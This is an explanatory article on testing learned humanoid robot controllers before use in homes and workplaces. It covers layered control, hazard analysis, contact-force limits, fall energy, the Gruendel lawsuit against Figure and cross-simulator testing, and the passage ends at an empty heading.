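# Testing learned whole-body control of humanoid robots before use in homes and workplaces

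## How learned humanoid control works, and why unit tests do not cover it

A humanoid robot is a machine of roughly human shape that works by itself in places built for people. Early humanoids, such as the first versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, moved under controllers that engineers had derived from the physics of the body. Many current ones move under a policy, which is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Engineers train the policy on recorded movement and simulated trial and error rather than writing out its behaviour. This changes the job of testing the robot before it works near people.

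### From an instruction to a torque

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to carry a cup across a kitchen and put it by the sink. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China, two other universities and the phone maker Honor, describes a control system, HumiAct, in enough detail to trace how such an instruction becomes joint movements.

At the top level, a language model splits the instruction into short subtasks (walk to the table, take the cup, turn, walk forward). It periodically checks camera images and either continues the current subtask, moves on to the next or revises the plan.

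Below it is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes the current subtask as its instruction, along with the head camera's picture and the robot's joint readings, and outputs a "chunk", a short sequence of future postures. Each posture specifies target positions for the body and head joints, an orientation for the whole body, and a command for the hands. In simulation, a chunk has 40 steps, and the robot carries out the first 30 at 20 steps a second before starting the next chunk. It therefore walks with the cup for a second and a half based on a single picture of the kitchen. On the physical robot, the model runs ten times a second, its chunks have 30 steps, and software blends each new chunk into the one already under way.

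The whole-body controller is the fast layer that moves the legs, trunk and arms together while keeping the robot balanced. HumiAct's controller tracks the chunk at 50 updates a second, using joint readings and body orientation but no camera images. If a child pushes a chair into the robot's path, the controller keeps the robot balanced and continues following the old chunk until the higher-level model supplies a new one.

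Last come the motor controllers, one for each joint, which apply torque. The usual rule is that of a damped spring,

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*}-q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle, $\dot q$ the joint's speed, and the two constants set stiffness and damping.

While the large network processes a new image, the robot is still executing the previous chunk of predicted movements. If the new chunk does not take this into account, it can begin with a jump, which would spill a full cup. *VioLA* (Albaba, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2026) feeds the network the movements already scheduled for the next moment, so that the new chunk continues them.

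### End-to-end and layered designs

In a fully end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into joint commands. Boston Dynamics describes something close to this, a single policy that maps images, joint readings and language to actions for the whole Atlas robot 30 times a second. Companies also use such language for systems with several layers. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's controller as "a single neural system", but it has three parts, all learned, that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction. System 1 turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets for the entire body at 200 Hz. System 0 tracks those targets at 1,000 Hz and keeps the robot balanced. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human help. The company does not report the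 number of attempts or failures, so the run shows that the system can do the task but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds.

For a tester, what passes between the layers matters more than the label. HumiAct passes joint positions, which an engineer can record, plot and compare with the hardware's limits. VioLA passes 128 numbers per step, a learned code for body and hand motion that people cannot read and only the matching controller can decode. VioLA uses this code to make the network's learning task easier. Reaching shifts the robot's weight and stepping changes what its hands can reach, so a network that predicts joint positions directly must learn to coordinate the body while also learning what the instruction calls for. In VioLA, a frozen controller already handles the coordination. On a real Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, the system succeeded in every locomotion trial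 and in 88.6% of manipulation trials, with five trials per task.

### How each part gets its behaviour

Most upper layers are trained by imitation learning. People demonstrate tasks, often by teleoperation (controlling the robot remotely), and the network is trained to match their actions. HumiAct's last training stage used 5,421 whole-body demonstrations. VioLA's training data contained 140.6 million frames, 93.2% of them from recordings of people with no robot present. The shared motion code makes these recordings usable for training.

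Both systems learn to turn random noise into movement. For a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a noise sample $\epsilon$, training mixes the two as $X_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + sA$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network the direction $A-\epsilon$ from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the network starts from new noise each time, so repeating a test with the same image and instruction can produce different chunks. HumiAct completed 14, 12 and 12 of 15 simulated routes without obstacles in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

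Whole-body controllers mostly come from reinforcement learning in simulation. Here the policy tries movements, a formula called the reward scores each step, and training raises the expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

in which $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. System 0 in Helix 02 is a network of 10 million parameters. Figure trained it to follow more than 1,000 hours of human motion across more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

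The reward is the nearest thing to a specification, but it defines the behaviour only loosely. In *Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization*, Manni, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) taught a G1 to pick up a box and carry it. They warn that standard reward tuning can produce a robot that kicks or drags the box. To address this, they split the task into phases such as approach, crouch, clamp and lift, gave each phase its own reward terms, and penalised falling back to an earlier phase. The phases exist only in training. On the real robot, one network runs the whole sequence and no outside program marks where crouching ends and lifting begins, so a tester has no "crouch" module to test separately.

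### What unit tests and model-based checks need

A unit test runs a small piece of software on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer set in advance. In a model-based check, an engineer writes equations for the machine's motion and the control rule, then calculates whether the controlled machine stays within limits. Both methods suited older humanoid controllers. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes these as having a planner that computed a reference motion from a simplified physics model and a lower layer that solved an optimisation problem to follow it under stated constraints. They lost ground because they took a great deal of labour to tune and even a small push could topple the robot. Learned controllers handle these problems better, though they bring a sim-to-real gap (a difference between behaviour in simulation and on the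 real robot) and tend to need retraining for new situations. They also lack most of what unit tests and model-based checks rely on.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Testers can try only a sample of them, and similar inputs do not reliably produce similar behaviour. *Beyond Decoupled Control* reports an experiment that changed only the images given to the policy. HumiAct completed 14 of the 15 simple routes with clean images, 11 with heavily blurred ones, and 7 with a uniform grey image. A recorded gait that used no camera completed 12. The policy did worse than this gait when given the grey image because it had come to depend on visual correction, and the corrections it now received were meaningless. Refreshing the camera image after each reset, a detail of the test setup that few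 people would have listed as a test case, raised HumiAct's score from 13 to 14 and that of GR00T, NVIDIA's public humanoid model, from 10 to 12.

Learned control also lacks the expected answer that a unit test needs. A robot can carry a cup across a kitchen in many good ways, and there is no table of correct joint angles for any of them. Testers call a rule that separates right results from wrong ones an oracle, and the common kind for robots checks only the final state. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of "pick the apple", where the robot should finish holding the apple. Such a rule doesn't cover what happens along the way. With its best planner, HumiAct finished 14 of 15 obstacle routes, but in 6 of the 15 runs (40%) the robot hit an obstacle with more than 10 newtons of force. At least five of the successful runs must therefore have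 included a collision, and they would count as failures if the obstacle were a toddler.

Metamorphic testing avoids part of this problem. The tester runs a task twice, the second time with a change whose effect is known, such as a reworded request, and compares the two movements, so there is no need to specify the correct movement in advance. One paper reports tests of five such relations between change and effect on five vision-language-action models, and recommends using them together with end-state rules. The tester still has to choose how large a difference counts as a failure.

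Unit testing also assumes that parts which pass separately will work together. In a walking robot, every movement changes the next camera image, so an error soon affects the robot's input. A slight drift to the left can produce a view that is missing from the training data, and the robot's response to that view may add to the drift. Figure similarly says that walking and handling objects together "resists clean decomposition". In HumiAct, keeping the movement policy fixed and changing only the language model that plans for it raised success on the obstacle routes from 6.7% to 93.3%, so a success rate measured with one planner tells a tester very little about the same policy with another. HumiAct's evidence from the combined task of walking up to an object and then handling it is weaker. The robot reached the object in 18 of 32 trials and finished the job in 5 of those 18, or 28%, compared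 with 36% when it started in place. The drop fits the paper's explanation that walking errors compound into handling errors, but 18 arrivals are too few to establish it.

For the model-based check the trouble is the equation. One does exist for the robot's own body, and physics simulators contain a version of it:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = S^{\top}\tau + J(q)^{\top} f.$$

The left side contains the masses times the accelerations, plus the effects of gravity and speed. The right side contains the motor torques $\tau$, which $S$ assigns to the joints, and the contact forces $f$ from the floor, the cup and anything else the robot touches, which $J$ converts into their effect on the joints. The contact forces depend on things nobody has measured, such as the grip of a wet tile. The torques depend on a camera image, through all the layers above. To complete the calculation, an engineer would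 need an equation for how the kitchen looks from every posture, and would then have to carry the result through a very large network.

Retraining can invalidate earlier test results because it adjusts weights that all behaviours share, whereas an edit to ordinary code leaves most other functions unchanged and their test results valid. *Beyond Decoupled Control* includes two versions of GR00T that started from the same public model but were fine-tuned differently. With heavy blur, the first completed 7 of 15 routes and the second 11. With the centre of the image covered, the first completed 12 and the second 10, though a difference of two routes could be chance. Even so, a tester who had approved the first version with a partly covered camera could not assume that the approval applied to the second.

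Testers are largely left with running the robot and watching it. *LEAP* (2026) points out that when a robot policy is built on a large pretrained model, an invalid action is discovered only after it has failed. Running the robot is slow, and *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works on verification in robot learning, adds that one wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware. The failure rates that matter are also far too low for a short trial to reveal. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day.

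### What ordinary tests still cover

Much of a humanoid's software is still conventional, and conventional tests suit it. Testers can check that a motor driver reports the joint's actual angle and that a joint limit holds no matter what command arrives. HumiAct's robot exchanges images and movement targets with a separate program that runs the large model, so testers can delay, corrupt or drop messages on that link and check the robot's response against a written rule. They can test the stop logic the same way, by pressing the button and measuring how soon the stop command reaches the motors.

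The G1 that carries boxes has a neat example. Its upper policy steers the legs and waist through five numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, pelvis height and forward lean. An ordinary line of code updates them,

$$c_t=\mathrm{clip}(c_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta,\;c_{\min},\;c_{\max}),$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's output, $\Delta$ a step size, and the clip function cuts off anything outside the robot's physical limits. A unit test can feed this line absurd values of $a_t$ and confirm that the command stays in range. It cannot confirm that the legs, which a second network drives, will follow the command without a fall.

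The share of conventional code is also shrinking. Figure's System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, which engineers could read and test one function at a time.

### Where humanoids work now

Most humanoids do not yet do household or factory work. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. More than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. That leaves under 3% for all other uses, including homes, although the entertainment category may include some household robots. Carmakers run pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant, according to the International Federation of Robotics, quoted in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026).

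Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. For the same half-year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists another estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, excluding consumer and military machines, while Fortune (2026) cites more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. All of these figures are small compared with the 5 million industrial robots reported in the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

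Humanoid shipments are growing fast, though. Worldwide shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 for the year so far, according to Counterpoint figures published on December 4 in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the increase came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places.

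## Setting the operating conditions, hazards and acceptance limits

A learned policy comes with no list of functions to check, so a humanoid's tester starts with a list of what the robot must not do. Atharv Kolhar, who tests robots at Figure but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026) that for the most autonomous robots such a list matters as much as performance benchmarks. The list has to exist before the first trial, because a company that looks at its results first can nearly always find a limit that its robot meets.

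### Safe for what, where and for whom

*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, began by asking what the robot should be safe for, where and for whom. The company chose industrial work in factories and warehouses because it could make assumptions about the people and the space there and then check them. Digit works inside a cell of physical barriers, which keep employees away from it whenever its movement or balance could endanger them. Staff on the site can intervene with a control pendant. Agility intends its fifth-generation robot to work outside the cell, with no barriers, at a safe distance from people.

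Few of those assumptions hold in a home. A toddler may crawl up behind the robot while it carries a pan, a cat may be asleep on the stairs, and visitors may never have seen the machine. Nobody there has had any training. Kolhar points out that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000 that has no safety certification and has not been through a standard test. Agility expects homes and shops to need far more advanced safety technology than factories, and more evidence that it works.

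The tester turns the answers into operating conditions, which are the places, people, tasks, objects and speeds for which the company claims the robot is safe. For a factory cell, the conditions might say that the robot moves closed boxes of up to 10 kg between a shelf and a conveyor, on dry, level concrete, and stops before anyone opens the gate. For a home, they might say that the robot carries dishes and laundry on one floor, never uses the stairs, carries no liquid hot enough to scald, and stands still when a small child is within two metres.

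Something has to enforce each of these conditions. In the factory, a switch on the gate can do it. The rule about children depends on a camera system that recognises a child under a blanket, or on a parent who never leaves the room. If neither is dependable, the tester has to judge the robot as if a child is present.

### The main hazards

The most obvious hazard of a two-legged robot is that it may fall on a person. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from an IEEE study group, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. It warns that a robot this heavy can trap anyone or anything beneath it, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. It also reports that all but two makers cover their robots in metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

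Like any moving machine, a humanoid can injure people by impact. It can strike someone with a hand, an elbow or a knee, walk into them, or push a door into them. It can also crush them, which takes less speed. Its elbows, knees and hips can trap a body part as they close, and its hand can trap a child's fingers against a worktop. The force lasts because the trapped person cannot pull away.

The robot can also do harm with the objects it holds, and limiting the arm's force does not protect people from boiling water. Prather and Keller note that robot dexterity still lags far behind that of the human hand, which matters a good deal when the robot is holding a kettle or a knife.

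Finally, the robot can misread an instruction. If told to clear the table, it may pick up a lit candle along with the plates. Prather and Keller add that a lifelike body encourages people to expect more understanding than the robot has, so they will probably give it instructions that it cannot interpret safely. An analysis that looks only for broken parts can easily miss this hazard, because it can occur when every part is working.

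*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social effects. An intruder who takes over a networked humanoid can deliberately cause any of the harms listed above.

### Hazard analysis step by step

Suppose the robot has to carry a mug of tea from the kitchen to someone on the sofa, in a flat where a toddler lives. A hazard analysis of this task runs roughly as follows.

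1. Describe the task and the operating conditions, including foreseeable misuse, such as a child hanging on the robot's arm.
2. For each hazard, write down the chain of events that leads to harm. Here one chain is that the toddler moves into the robot's path, the robot steps on a foot, loses its balance and falls on the child.
3. Estimate how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could get out of the way.
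4. Reduce the risk, first by changing the design (a lidded cup, a lighter arm), then by adding protective functions such as a speed limit, and only then through warnings and training.
5. Write an acceptance limit for whatever risk remains, together with the test that will check it.
6. Repeat the analysis, because a protective measure can bring a hazard of its own.

Agility had added a safety controller outside an earlier version of its Digit robot, and the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed. Later versions carry the safety controller on board and can come to a controlled stop before the power goes off.

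Engineers have two standard ways of finding the chains of events in step 2. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the machine's parts, list how each can fail and trace the effect. This suits batteries, motor drivers and cables. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they start from what should happen and apply a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "late", "more" and "reverse". They therefore also find cases in which every part works but the robot still does the wrong thing.

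The table applies it to one point in a layered robot, where the vision-language-action model passes a chunk of movements to the whole-body controller.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible harm | Limit to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No new chunk arrives | The robot follows the old chunk into the child | Longest time it may keep walking without a new chunk |
| Late | The chunk rests on a picture taken before the child moved | The same | Greatest permitted age of the image |
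| More | The arm moves further or faster than the task needs | A blow, or spilt tea | Highest hand speed |
| Reverse | The robot steps backwards | It treads on a child behind it | No backward step into a space it has not seen |
| Other than | The robot gives the tea to the child | A scald | Who may receive hot drinks |

An ordinary program can check the first three limits. Checking the last one requires the robot to recognise a child, hot tea and the act of handing over, probably using another neural network.

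### Why the usual risk score misleads

FMEA normally ranks failures by a risk priority number,

$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D,$$

where $S$ is severity, $O$ is how often the failure occurs and $D$ is how hard it is to detect, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Kolhar shows the weakness with two failures. A catastrophic one that is rare and easy to detect scores $10 \times 1 \times 1 = 10$. A minor one that is rare and almost impossible to detect scores $1 \times 1 \times 10 = 10$. The ranking treats them as equal.

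Multiplying the scores can also put failures in the wrong order. If a fall onto a toddler has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3, the product is 60. A towel that the robot often drops, with scores of 2, 8 and 4, gets 64, so a team working down the list would deal with the towel first. The multiplication has no sound basis because the scores only rank failures, and a severity of 10 does not mean five times the harm of a severity of 2.

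Experienced engineers who know how their software fails use judgement to correct for this. Kolhar argues that this is much harder with a neural network, whose failures depend on context. Before trials, nobody knows the occurrence score of a learned behaviour, and the detection score is little better known because it depends on tests that do not exist yet.

Kolhar recommends using HAZOP with a risk priority matrix, which keeps severity and likelihood on separate axes and assigns an action to each cell. A company can then require a design change or a protective function for any hazard that could kill or maim, however unlikely it seems. Likelihood is still a guess, but a low estimate can no longer offset a fatal severity. The proposal draws on two car-industry standards and includes no trial on a humanoid, so the case for it rests on the flaw in multiplying the scores, not on evidence that the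 matrix finds more hazards.

### How hard a robot may touch a person

The numerical limits for impact and crushing come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporates its content, and the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions places the limit values in Part 2. The specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part, from transient contact, a brief blow after which the body part can move away. For most body regions, the transient limits are twice the quasi-static limits, but the specification allows no such increase for the head. These are the specification's values for six regions.

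| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Brief blow (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | none given | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | none given | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |

IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for edges and tools, while force limits usually govern contact with broad or padded surfaces. The pressure limit for the middle of the forehead is 130 N/cm², so a bolt head of 0.6 cm² reaches it at 78 N.

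A robot's engineers control speed more easily than force, so they convert one into the other. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out the reasoning. The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$, which at the force limit $F_{\max}$ has absorbed the energy

$$E_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

It then assumes the worst, namely that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part. With $m_h$ as the effective mass of the body part and $m_r$ that of the robot, this gives the highest permitted closing speed:

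$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac{1}{m_h}+\frac{1}{m_r}\right)^{-1}.$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses the same relation to limit a robot's speed according to the body part it might hit. For a humanoid arm that acts like a 3 kg mass while holding the mug, $\mu$ against the skull is 1.78 kg and the highest permitted speed is 0.25 m/s, a very slow reach. At 1.5 m/s the formula predicts a force of about 780 N, six times the limit. Against the chest, the same arm may move at up to 1.06 m/s, because the chest is softer and the force limit there is higher.

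A robot hand moving at worktop height, about 90 cm, would hit an adult at the waist but a small child in the face or head. A speed that is acceptable among standing adults may therefore be several times too high around a small child in a family kitchen.

### Measuring the contact

To check the calculation, testers let the robot hit an instrument that compresses like the body. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) described an early instrument that copied the stiffness of different body regions and measured static and dynamic forces. The ISO test method *Robotics* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) covers the instrument's design and calibration, its force and pressure sensors, and the choice of contact locations. The tester places the instrument where a person could be, drives the robot into it and compares the recorded force curve with the limits.

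*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which tested two industrial arms, applied a limit of 280 N to the first half second of a clamping contact and 140 N after that. Each limit gave a maximum speed, and the lower of the two was the permitted speed.

*ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, points out that it is also ambiguous. Suppose the robot pins a hand against a table, senses the contact and quickly withdraws. One definition in the specification makes this a clamping contact because the hand could not move away. Another requires the pressure to last for an extended time, so the same contact would count as a brief blow, which doubles both the force limit for the hand and the permitted speed. A test plan should therefore state which interpretation it uses.

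The worst impact is harder to measure for a learned policy than for a conventional industrial arm, which repeats a programmed path, so testers can find its fastest point and measure there. A humanoid may reach for the same cup in a different way each time, with more or less of its body weight behind the hand, so measuring a few reaches gives no upper bound on the impact of the next one. The practical solution is to cap the speed with a function separate from the policy and measure the impact at that cap, in the postures that put the most mass behind the hand.

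### What the limits protect against

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO/TS 15066 limits the load in an unintended contact to the onset of pain and prohibits sharp shapes on the robot's surface. Pain starts well before serious injury, so the load limit leaves a safety margin.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests in which volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits but could bear loads above them. Even at the highest loads they could bear, nearly all had no marks, and the rest had minor bruises. Like the specification, the study uses the third quartile as the representative value, which means that three quarters of the people measured feel pain at or below a limit set this way.

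The data also have gaps. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that about 29 body locations have published pain thresholds and that most of the studies tested pinching or clamping, not impact. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts, gives limits only for body regions up to the shoulders, so it omits the head. A new standard for biomechanical thresholds is meant to replace part of ISO/TS 15066, and work on it began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The existing limits are based on measurements of adults, so a tester who applies them to a toddler or a frail 85-year-old is extrapolating.

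### The energy of a fall

The contact limits are of little use for a falling humanoid. Take Prather and Keller's average robot, 66 kg and 1.63 m tall, and treat it as a uniform rod that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, which releases

$$E = mg\,\frac{L}{2} = 66 \times 9.81 \times 0.815 \approx 530\ \text{J}.$$

The top of the robot hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$, or 6.9 m/s. The formula for permitted energy allows 0.056 J for the skull and, in a brief blow, about 1.6 J for the chest. A person under the robot would receive only part of the 530 J, but even a thousandth of it is more than nine times the skull's limit. Once the robot has come to rest, a quarter of its weight on someone's chest is 160 N, above the clamping limit of 140 N.

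Halving the robot's mass halves the energy of its fall, but the result is still thousands of times what the skull may absorb, and no plausible padding makes up the difference. The acceptance limit for falls therefore has to cover how often the robot falls and who is within reach when it does. In a factory cell, a barrier further away than the robot is tall, with some allowance for stumbling, mostly keeps people out of reach. A narrow kitchen has no room for that distance.

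### The Gruendel lawsuit

A lawsuit against Figure concerns who sets such limits and whether a company keeps to them. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that, according to the complaint, Gruendel's impact tests on the Figure 02 robot measured impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", and he estimated the force at more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cutting a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee.

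Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a longer account of the filing, reports Gruendel's allegation that Figure had no adequate safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment when he joined in October 2024. Gruendel says he wrote a safety roadmap that Figure presented to investors, and that the chief engineer cut it back after the funding round closed. He also alleges that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop and removed a safety feature because the engineer disliked how it looked.

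Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after written warnings and weeks after a favourable review and a pay rise. By his account, the company said the reason was a change of business direction. Figure later told CNBC that it dismissed him for "poor performance" and that it will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that he brings three claims under California law, two for retaliation and one for wrongful termination. One of the statutes presumes retaliation when a dismissal follows a complaint within 90 days, though the employer can rebut this. He seeks lost pay, punitive damages and other relief. None of the claims had been tested at trial by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

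The allegations about force are less surprising than they sound. The arm in the example above exceeds the pain limit for the head six times over at an ordinary reaching speed, and a humanoid strong enough for useful work can probably injure someone badly. Gruendel's two figures are ratios, which mean little without the body region, the threshold and the speed of the arm. The allegations about planning are more serious for a tester because, if true, they mean Figure had already cut back its safety plan before Gruendel measured how hard the robot could hit.

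### Targets for protective functions

Some limits hold only if a protective function, such as the hand-speed cap or the emergency stop, works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machinery, grades each function by performance level (PL), based on its probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to protect.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between them |
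|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 million to 100 million |

The hazard analysis determines which level a function needs. Under the standard, this depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid it. A hazard that could cause serious injury requires PL c when the person exposed is a trained worker who enters the cell once a week and can step aside. If a toddler is near the robot all day and cannot get away, the same hazard requires PL e, which means a failure rate at least ten times lower.

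These rates add up across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, they run for 20 million hours in total. Across that fleet, a function that just qualifies as PL d will fail dangerously about 20 times a year, and one at the better end of the band about twice. A failure can injure someone only if the function is needed before anyone repairs it.

A performance level grades the protective function, not how well the robot does its tasks. A robot with a PL d emergency stop can still drop every tenth plate, and good task performance does not show that anyone has assessed the stop. If the policy commands a dangerous speed several times a day and a PL d limiter catches it each time, people are exposed to that speed only when the limiter fails, so the policy can be far less reliable than the limiter.

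This arrangement works only for dangers that the function can detect. A robot that slowly and gently hands a kitchen knife to a four-year-old breaks no limit on force or speed. Without a function that detects this situation, a performance level has nothing to apply to, so the tester needs a target for the policy itself, such as at most one harmful action in a stated number of hours. Showing that a robot meets such a target can take a very large number of trials.

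## Testing in physics simulation and on a tethered robot

In simulation, a tester can run the policy tens of thousands of times a day on one computer, and falls cause no damage. A program called a physics engine computes the robot's motion from the forces on it. Testers usually run the policy under randomly varied conditions, repeat the runs in a second physics engine, and then check the software that carries commands to the motors. Finally, they test the real robot on a gantry, an overhead frame with a strap that catches the robot if it falls.

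### Randomised runs

Domain randomisation means changing the simulated physics at random from one run to the next. Engineers use it in training so that the policy learns to handle varied floors and loads, and testers use it to check whether the policy can. For a humanoid that carries a cup across a kitchen, a tester might vary the floor's friction, the cup's mass, the delay between camera image and movement, and the strength and timing of a push.

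The test ranges should come from the operating conditions, not from the training settings. If training covered friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0 and the tester copies that range, no run will include a wet tile with a coefficient of 0.2.

Testers should vary the direction and strength of pushes systematically, because a robot can be steady in one direction and weak in another. *ADP* (2026) suddenly changes the speed of a simulated humanoid's trunk by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m/s, in each of four directions. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) instead applies constant forces of up to 30 N to a two-legged robot and times how long it stays up, with a limit of ten seconds. One policy lasted 8.48 seconds on average, and another trained against deliberate disturbances lasted 9.71 seconds. Such averages can hide a weak direction, so testers should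 also report the results for each direction.

Even a large random test covers little time. *AnSER* (2026) evaluated controllers for the G1 and another two-legged robot in 1,000 walking runs of ten seconds and 2,000 push tests of five seconds. Each set totals less than three hours.

### A second physics engine

Every physics engine approximates contact differently, and a policy can come to depend on the quirks of the one it trained in. Running the policy in a different engine exposes some of this dependence before anyone risks the hardware. It also exposes simple mistakes in how engineers have connected the policy to the rest of the system.

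*Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Chekuri, Mohammed and colleagues, describes several such mistakes. SONIC is a learned whole-body controller from NVIDIA that follows recorded human motion and was first shown on the G1. The team moved it to the X2 Ultra, a humanoid with 31 joints, training it in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator and testing it in the MuJoCo physics engine. After 16,000 training iterations, the policy completed all 15 test motions in Isaac Lab without a fall. On a MuJoCo benchmark of standing and walking, the first-round policy fell after 2.43 seconds on average, and early versions had done better than late ones.

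One cause was the shape of the feet. The Isaac Lab model gave each foot a single solid surface, while the MuJoCo model used a cluster of small spheres, which touch the floor at many separate points. The team first tried to soften MuJoCo's contacts, without success. It then changed Isaac Lab one feature at a time until the failure appeared there too. The 16,000-iteration policy did not fall with extra joint friction or a different motor model, but it fell in two thirds of the motions with sphere feet.

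The other cause was that the training and deployment software put the six numbers describing the robot's desired heading in different orders. The policy receives these numbers as a list made from the first two columns of a rotation matrix. For a robot facing straight ahead, the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The training software read them row by row, as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, while the deployment software read them column by column, as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The team's automatic checks missed the error because they compared summary figures such as the list's overall magnitude, which is the same in either order. Standing motions also hid the error because they hardly use the heading. In a walking test, the robot was facing almost exactly the wrong way within half a second.

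Correcting the order took one line of code and no retraining, and it raised the average time before a fall from 2.43 to 5.48 seconds. After retraining with matching feet, the policy lasted the full 30 seconds in every run. The team initially blamed the feet for nearly the whole problem but later withdrew that explanation. Testers should therefore compare the policy's inputs number by number before they adjust any physics.

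*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports a much larger drop between simulators, which is harder to interpret. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T model succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a MuJoCo benchmark but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The objects, lighting and table layouts differed as well as the physics, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. All seven models in the study scored zero, which could also be due to a mismatch in how the test software passes images and commands. Kim rules this out because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. But scripted controllers do not normally use camera images, so this one could have succeeded even if the images reached the models in the wrong form.

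### Checking the deployment software

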